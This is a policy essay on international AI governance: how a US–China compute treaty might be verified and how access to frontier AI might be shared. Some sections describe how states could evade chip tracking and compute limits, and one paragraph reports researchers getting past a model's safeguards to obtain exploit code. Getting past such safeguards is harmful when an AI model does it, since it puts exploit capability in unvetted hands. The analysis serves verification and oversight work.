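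Developers could also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that models never learn it. O'Brien and colleagues found that this produces safeguards that are harder to remove. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes research into "unlearning", which would erase such knowledge after training, but describes these methods as early-stage. Filtering seems promising for biology, since few customers need a model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous. It is much less promising for hacking, because a model that can repair a program's flaws can usually find them too.

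### If only one country acts

Suppose Chinese laboratories could publish a model with some dangerous ability today, and Western ones three months from now, roughly the gap between them in the autumn. A rule that delays such releases by six months would have these effects:

| Who adopts the rule | When anyone can first download such a model |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Today |
| Western countries only | Today |
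| China only | In three months |
| Both | In six months |

While Chinese open models are ahead, a Western rule protects nobody from them. A Chinese rule would help only until Western developers caught up. Thresholds and tests have the same weakness, because an attacker can use whichever country's model has the fewest restrictions.

Washington can bar American agencies and companies from using Chinese models, which would guard against hidden flaws. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee warned in their November report that ordinary tests may miss such flaws. But a ban won't stop criminals from using the models, since they are already breaking the law. Building competitive American open models, as the committees also want, would reduce dependence on China but give attackers more strong models to download.

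A country can improve its own security without anyone's consent, and the NCSC's evidence suggests this would prevent most of the current harm. For more dangerous models, delaying the publication of weights would work only if at least Washington and Beijing took part. Both have reason to want a delay, because each country's enemies can use a published hacking tool. Such a deal would also be easier to check than a limit on training, because everyone can see when a company publishes weights.

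## Could a US–China agreement be verified?

A limit on training is much harder to check than a promise to delay publishing weights, because training happens on chips inside closed buildings. Each government would need to know where the other's chips are, what they are running, how large each training run is, and whether researchers are carrying on in secret. Inspectors could probably cover the biggest data centres within months of a deal. Nobody has a reliable way to find a few hundred hidden chips, and clusters that small become more useful as developers learn to do more with less compute.

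### A draft treaty and its limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
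| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Post-training an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping more computing power than 16 H100 chips in one cluster | Only in declared, monitored buildings |

The treaty's limits are strict enough to stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3, a December 2024 model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Beijing's draft export rules use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They added a separate limit on post-training because many existing models already exceed 10²⁴, and some have public weights.

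The 16-chip rule exists to make a forbidden run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. An H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. Either way, the training would have to stay secret for a long time. But the limit on post-training is ten times lower, so the same 16 chips would reach it in six months, or about ten weeks on the paper's assumptions. This is a serious gap in verification, because post-training accounts for most of the difference between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

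### How better algorithms erode a limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If that continued after the treaty took effect, 16 hidden H100s would become much more useful:

| Years after the treaty | Operations needed to match today's 10²⁴ model | Time on 16 H100s at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
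| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 8 days |

By the fifth year, the training run would no longer need permission. A cheat who waited 19 months for better algorithms and then trained for 11 months would finish in two and a half years, instead of the five it would take if they started at once.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. AI may also be speeding up the search for better methods. If methods now improve twice as fast as before, the operations needed fall ninefold each year, and after two years the five-year run would take three weeks.

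The draft treaty would therefore ban not just large training runs but also research that advances frontier AI. Otherwise governments would have to keep lowering the limit on training runs until it covered ordinary computers.

### Counting the chips

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared buildings and hand over a register of the chips' types, numbers and locations. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had supervised their destruction.

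Inspectors could compare the register with factory records, which should work well for new production because so few companies make advanced chips and their memory. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, could not easily sign the treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement with Washington. China would also have to admit inspectors to SMIC and its memory factories, which it may resist while America is trying to hold those factories back.

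Inspectors would need to follow each chip from the factory to the building where it runs, because they can't always tell who has the chips from how many a factory made. Huawei, for example, got its TSMC dies through another company.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest. Most of those probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but nobody could be sure.

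The owners of smuggled chips in China would have to admit to having them, so an honest register would probably require an amnesty.

Even very good tracking would leave many chips untracked. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", a deal in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The other 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips.

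### Searching for hidden data centres

Chips turn electricity into heat, which makes a large data centre hard to hide. About 10,000 H100s draw ten megawatts and usually need cooling towers, which look odd on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software that found every data centre above ten megawatts in a set of satellite images. It missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four.

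Combining their account of what a cluster looks like with the arithmetic above shows what each size of hidden cluster could do:

| Hidden H100s | How it looks from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling units like a hospital's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Has cooling towers and draws 10 megawatts | 3 days | 8 years |
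| 100,000 | Is very hard to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |

Satellites alone can't enforce the draft treaty's limit, since a computing cluster that looks like part of a hospital could exceed it in a month. They could enforce a limit of 10²⁷, which two other proposals use, much better. But that limit would allow training runs a thousand times larger, and better algorithms would weaken it too.

Electricity records can help inspectors find hidden data centres, because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters and Bitcoin mines. Inspectors would also need the local power company's cooperation, and a government hiding a data centre could tell the company to lie. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively hiding a site, outsiders can't rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. They rely on public research, so intelligence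 agencies may be able to do better.

A cheat might instead spread the work over ordinary devices in millions of homes. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run across multiple locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. Nobody could secretly recruit so many home devices, so this is much less worrying than a warehouse.

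### Location checks built into chips

A register would be easier to keep accurate if each chip's location could be checked remotely. In a ping-based check, a server sends the chip a message over a secure channel and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. The method is accurate enough to identify which country a chip is in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*.

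Congress may soon require something like this for exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, Legis1 reported. By 8 December 2026 the act was in the House's annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, but the department could accept company statements or "periodic" audits instead of a ping. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence first. The objection is sound, and the department could meet it by making the visits random.

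The chip industry disputes that the technology is ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer who is sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is easier to believe because independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that he was right about the technology.

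Opponents also fear that hackers could exploit the location feature to attack the systems that chips run, as Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. Supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill doesn't require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. That answers the most alarming version of the objection, but any new channel into a chip still needs careful protection.

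The bill would help only a little in verifying an agreement with China. It covers American chips sent abroad, so it wouldn't give Beijing any information about data centres in Texas. It would also show only where a chip is, not how it is being used. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excludes consumer hardware. A skilled attacker might be able to fake a chip's location by extracting the secret key that identifies it and using that key on another machine in an approved country.

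### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could start work as soon as governments let them into data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says physical inspections need no new technology. Nuclear inspections already happen on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities and has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place.

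Cameras and seals can show that nobody has moved a chip, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need evidence about the calculations it runs. The draft treaty would have the operator declare what each group of chips has done, and inspectors would rerun part of the work to see whether they get the same result.

Inspectors needn't repeat much of the work. Suppose the operator divides its record into 10,000 pieces and has falsified 1% of them. If inspectors pick 300 pieces at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece, and they repeat only 3% of the work. To repeat it, they need the code, the data and suitable chips. They also have to allow for tiny differences in rounding, which can change a result even when nobody has cheated.

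An operator could also leave forbidden work out of the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to catch this. It would tap the network traffic going in and out of a cluster and keep evidence that both sides could trust, so inspectors could compare the declared work with the actual traffic. The design is schematic, and the device would not cover chips that a country hasn't declared.

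Another option is to make large training runs physically difficult. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that are only running one, so inspectors could require slow cables between chips. Customers could still use existing models. But the slow connections on Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips didn't stop Chinese companies from training models on them. A treaty would need much tighter limits, and researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips.

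Chips could eventually monitor themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to build monitoring features that could withstand secret cheating by a government, though less secure versions would be possible in months. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. Until such features exist, they propose giving inspectors continuous access to the chips and switching off any whose use nobody can verify.

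The draft concentrates on training because training is much easier to detect than misuse of an existing model. This was reasonable in August 2025, when existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research. By October 2026, METR thought AI was the main cause of the speed-up at Anthropic. Under a treaty signed now, inspectors would also have to check whether permitted models were designing their successors, which would mean looking at what people ask those models to do.

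### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Sceptics argue that a slowdown has to wait for better monitoring technology, which could take years to develop. Governments won't accept monitoring that exposes their companies' secrets, and monitoring that protects those secrets isn't yet reliable against a state. If China owns the building that houses a monitoring device, its engineers could take the device apart, extract its keys, or use a laser to change individual bits in its memory.

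Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reply that people can verify an agreement now. They would send American and Chinese inspectors into the other country's leading laboratories, with read-only access to messages, code, experiment records and data on chip use. The inspectors could question staff and use AI to search the records. Amodei wants something similar for American companies, but with evaluators from outside organisations instead of a rival government.

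This should work well against large, unauthorised training runs. A run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks produces bills and logs, and many employees know about it. The same approach would be less reliable for a limit on how much AI speeds up research. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with its help, couldn't settle on a precise figure for this speed-up. Chinese inspectors in a less helpful company would probably do worse. An agreement should therefore set rules about things inspectors can count, such as chips or operations.

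Foreign inspectors would learn a great deal. A spy gets some of an AI company's secrets, late and at some risk, while an inspector could read them every day. Choussat and Khoja are therefore too quick to argue that inspections wouldn't change much because states can already steal these secrets easily. The country with better methods would also give away more than it received. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues accept both leaks and the loss of America's technological lead as drawbacks of their treaty.

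Arms control offers ways to limit what inspectors learn. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they left, but couldn't enter the factories. Under the AI draft, inspectors would read code and data on site or through a secure system, and couldn't carry away storage devices. But someone who reads a laboratory's training code learns how to train the model and can remember the important parts, whereas a Soviet inspector could count American warheads without learning how to build one.

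An enemy could also use a register of data centres to choose targets. Military leaders may dislike this, but Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage, because each side could threaten the other's chips if the other broke the treaty.

### Research that needs few chips

Inventing a better algorithm can take very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s is half of what the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world.

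A state that cheats by doing secret research still has to use what it discovers. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so its researchers would need bigger clusters to find out which ones work at scale. If inspectors review the code for every sizeable training run, they can ask where an unfamiliar method came from. This wouldn't catch a state that also had a large hidden data centre.

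People are easier to monitor than small computing clusters. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. The paper lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban, including interviews, resident auditors, automated code review, and sting operations. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects, and governments could set up whistleblower schemes without any new technology.

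The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret government project is far more dangerous than reporting a fraudulent bank, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Even so, members of a small team that their government chose for loyalty might never come forward.

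Inspectors who receive a tip need to arrive quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. Perhaps the threat of inspection deters cheating, but governments may also fear the embarrassment of accusing another country and finding nothing. An AI agreement would need routine surprise inspections, so that an inspection wouldn't imply an accusation.

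If AI systems take over the research, even whistleblowers become less useful, because a secret project would need fewer people who might object. The project would still need chips, which is why Scher names secret data centres as the most difficult problem. The remedies also carry a danger, because a government that monitors every AI researcher's computer and reviews papers before publication could easily use the same powers against its critics.

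### How much warning is enough

An agreement can survive some secret cheating if the other side finds out in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time that leaves. In the model, the leading country pauses while a rival six months behind secretly continues. The rival takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because at first it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

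Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later the rival starts cheating, the faster it could catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months. If it costs twice as much, neither country has enough reason to join.

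Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the argument, so month 18.9 is not a reliable basis for planning a treaty. The model also includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the harm from exposed secrets, which could make an agreement much less attractive. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for Plan A, whose scenario includes a five-year pause. The obvious remedy is to slow the growth of compute. The draft treaty would allow limits on chip production, though chipmakers and their customers would fight them.

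In the same model, a rival with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This gives some support to Amodei's wish to keep export controls during negotiations. But Beijing may refuse to sign an agreement that preserves its shortage of chips.

Washington and Beijing could begin with the rules that are easiest to check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A similar AI agreement might limit only the largest training runs and put inspectors in the biggest data centres. It would slow AI less than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants, but cheating would take tens of thousands of chips.

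Even this would need officials who could judge what the inspectors found. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for diplomacy on reducing AI risks, and that China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI either. If an inspector found a suspicious training run in Hangzhou today, several agencies in Washington would first have to decide which of them should assess it.

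## How could access to frontier AI be shared?

A government that stops training frontier models and admits inspectors will want something in return, and countries that still have such models could offer it some of the benefits. Countries with no frontier laboratory want a share too, with or without a treaty. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the possibilities into the resources for building AI, the use of finished systems, and money. A finer division shows how much they differ:

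| What a country shares | What the recipient gains | Can the giver withdraw it? | Effect on dangerous abilities | What somebody must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use through a service | The newest model's work, without the cost of training it | Yes, within minutes | Small if the provider screens users, though distillation can copy some abilities | Who the users are and what they ask for |
| Guaranteed compute | The means to train or run its own models | Yes if rented, hardly if delivered as chips | Depends on what the recipient trains | Where the chips are and what they run |
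| Weights | A permanent copy that it can alter | No | Large, because users can remove the safeguards | What the model can do, before release |
| Research on better training | Stronger models from the same chips | No | Large, and it weakens any limit based on compute | Whether recipients keep to agreed limits |
| Safety methods | Better tests and safeguards | No | Usually small, but some tests show how to misuse a model | What the material reveals, before sharing |
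| Money | Whatever it chooses to buy | Only future payments | Little direct effect | How companies count their profits, and who gets paid |

Recipients want access that the provider can't take back, while providers want to keep that power (third column). Having a model's weights makes a country independent of the provider because nobody can take them back, which also makes them risky to share. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could plan around access to a service and then lose it, or have to accept conditions such as buying only the provider's cloud services. Rented compute is a reasonable compromise because the recipient can train models in its own languages and the provider can stop a training run that looks dangerous.

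### Access in return for restraint

The simplest bargain would give countries AI services, compute or money if they accept safety rules. Dennis and colleagues suggest an alliance whose members develop AI safely and keep high-risk models from everyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a harsher version that would also require members to restrict trade in AI products with countries that fail to meet the standard.

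The race model of Armstrong and colleagues helps to show what a leader should offer a rival. Suppose the enmity between the two, e, is 1, so the loser gets nothing. If the winner credibly promises a third of its winnings, the loser gets half as much as the winner keeps, which has the same effect on incentives as lowering e to 0.5. If both sides know each other's capability, the leader's safety is again its lead divided by e:

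| What the leader shares | Lead | e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 70% |
| A third of the winnings | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Technology that halves its lead | 0.15 | 1 | 85% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.5 | 70% |

Sharing the proceeds of advanced AI makes the race safer because losing matters less, but sharing the technology itself can cancel that gain by narrowing the gap between the rivals. Dennis and colleagues make a similar point, citing models in which sharing technology prompts a lagging country to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

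But the rival has to believe the promise, and the record of such promises is poor. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and only five of 31 gave that much in 2023. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit to donating part of any enormous profits they later earned. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, in which investors' returns were capped and any excess would go to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

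Governments have tried this kind of bargain with nuclear technology. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which countries would give uranium to an international agency for use in power, medicine and farming. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 but never became the main supplier. The United States and its allies mostly sent reactors, fuel and training directly to other countries, which promised in exchange to use them peacefully.

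Some of this help contributed to weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The United States also supplied a research reactor to Iran in 1967. In 2010 Iran said it was enriching uranium to nearly 20% to make fuel for that reactor. Uranium enriched to that level is much closer to weapons grade than the fuel in most power stations.

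The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set stricter terms. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Shared technology is only one reason the number stayed low, since many countries also relied on American or Soviet protection.

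A fuel bank addresses a narrower problem. A country that fears losing its supply of reactor fuel has a reason to enrich its own uranium, which would also bring it closer to a bomb. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million towards a reserve that the IAEA could sell from if politics interrupted a country's supply. Governments added about $100 million, and the bank in Kazakhstan received its 90 tonnes of uranium in 2019. No country drew on it in its first five years, perhaps only because the ordinary market worked. The bank also didn't persuade Iran to give up enrichment. Several developing countries had opposed the idea because they feared it would weaken their right to make their own fuel.

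An AI version of a nuclear fuel bank could keep a strong model running in a neutral country for customers whose supplier cuts them off. Unlike uranium, which lasts for decades, a model can fall behind within months, so the bank would need a steady supply of new models from the same companies and governments whose reliability its customers doubt.

### A joint laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none could easily afford large particle accelerators alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same cost argument for AI, and adds that one shared project could be safer than many separate ones if every new frontier developer brings its own risks. It describes three versions of a "CERN for AI". One would build frontier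 models, another would work on public goods such as clean energy, and the third would study how to control AI.

CERN is a poor model for building frontier systems. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas a frontier laboratory would have to keep many of its results secret. CERN's yearly budget is also only about 1.4 billion Swiss francs, less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure every three weeks. Access can end for political reasons even at CERN, which stopped cooperating with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

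CERN is a much better model for safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a project with exceptional compute, engineers and access to models. It would publish its safety findings and license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members. Companies could help pay for it. For example, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that leading laboratories should agree to devote a fixed percentage of their profits or research hours to safety. The project's researchers would still need the newest models, but the companies that own those models might not want foreign governments' scientists to examine them.

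Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends a commercial precedent, Intelsat, an international organisation that owned a global system of communications satellites. The United States held 61% of it when it began in 1964, and that share shrank as other countries joined. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and like communications satellites, it would be mainly a commercial technology.

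Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a detailed plan for a project with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do it inside. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, the other founders would share 15%, and later investors and other countries would hold the rest, though companies that invested would get no vote.

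Washington could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders. The project would encrypt its weights and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require six founders to agree. But the weights must be unlocked for the model to run, and half the data centres would be on American soil, so the plan gives every founder's leaders access to kill switches. If each switch works independently, any founder could also use one to stop the whole project during an unrelated quarrel.

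Other countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The plan also sets aside 10% of the shares for these countries, half divided equally and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get roughly 1% of all shares.

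The plan encourages China to join as a later investor, and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that easier. But even if China bought all 23% of the shares meant for later investors, it couldn't block a major decision by itself. That is a weak offer to a country only months behind the US in AI. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over Intelsat, stayed out, and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

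Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and probably wrong in its details. Forethought also wants the project to pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would speed up AI in the hope of gaining enough of a lead to slow down later. People who doubt that governments would slow down once ahead have reason to be wary of the plan.

### One agency for the most capable systems

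*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single international body, created by treaty, carry out all advanced AI development, while member countries observe a moratorium on it at home. Any country could join, but the body would select researchers for their expertise and screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks. It would test its products for danger before releasing them and share the benefits with all members, including those without access to the research.

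The United States proposed something like this for nuclear energy in June 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch also insisted that no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules.

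The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto. Under the American plan, it would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb and tested one in August 1949.

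An AI agency would face the same dispute about who gives up what first. Amodei's wish to protect the American lead during a slowdown resembles Baruch's order of steps, and Beijing could object for the same reasons Moscow did. There is also less time, because the United States had the bomb to itself for four years but its lead in AI is only months. An agency would be easier to create if both countries feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other, since neither could then expect to gain much by staying outside.

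### What poorer countries need

Most countries will never train a frontier model and mainly need affordable access to one. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a million input tokens and a million output tokens on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $18, or about 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Prices have fallen a lot since. At OpenRouter's average price in late November 2026, two million tokens cost about 28 cents, though that average mostly reflects cheaper models.

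For ordinary uses, lack of internet access is now probably a bigger obstacle than price, and a clinic without electricity can't use Claude even if it's free. Dennis and colleagues report that a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

Countries that want to build their own systems need compute and engineers. Several governments could share a pool of chips and allocate time on it, much as CERN does with its machines, or rich countries could pay for poorer countries' cloud services, as donors pay for vaccines through the organisation Gavi. Either would achieve little without people who know how to use the compute. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

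Funding for wider access to AI has been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, America's Export-Import Bank authorised less than $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. A later American programme pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, but customers elsewhere might use software to hide their location and get the lower price.

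At the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the groups consulted before the meeting, only governments ranked building up countries' abilities first, while most others put safety first. A proposal that offers only safety rules is therefore unlikely to win over many governments.

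### Project Glasswing

A private company, Anthropic, ran the largest recent experiment in sharing a dangerous model. In April 2026 it decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and gave it to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, which would be about $2 million each if the first 50 or so partners shared it equally. It also promised $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

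By June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Flaws were now taking longer to repair than to find. The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

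Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Five months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rival to Mythos at hacking. Limited release gave defenders roughly seven months from April. This time was valuable to the organisations in the programme, but Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need such tools.

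A private company also decided who would be protected first. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, writes that foreign diplomats were frustrated because the programme was initially limited to American participants. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary under Obama, wants Washington to include trusted allies in its safety reviews of leading models.

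Anthropic still restricts its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use the current one, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. This is a practical way to give the public most of a model's benefits while limiting who can use its riskiest abilities. The approach depends on the safeguards, and a dispute over those safeguards led to the American order in June.

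### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a few partners. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Amodei that both models were subject to export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

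An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the report came from Amazon researchers and concerned Fable. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone could already download. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from capabilities they could get for free elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but other laboratories can repeat the test.

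On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about failures of its safeguards, and computing power for testing.

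The order lasted 18 days, but it affected allies as well as rivals. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes makes it harder to gather evidence for dealing with a shared crisis. In Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the strategy behind the American export programme was "no longer relevant" to the government's decision makers.

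At the G7 summit that month, Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners", according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. A written agreement would be better than sudden orders if it set out when Washington could cut off a partner and with how much notice. Without such terms, partners would still depend on the goodwill of whoever is in office. Kerry counts 46 countries already putting public money into their own AI projects.

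### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China presents its offer as more inclusive. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) describes it as an independent body of governments, based in Shanghai, that will promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

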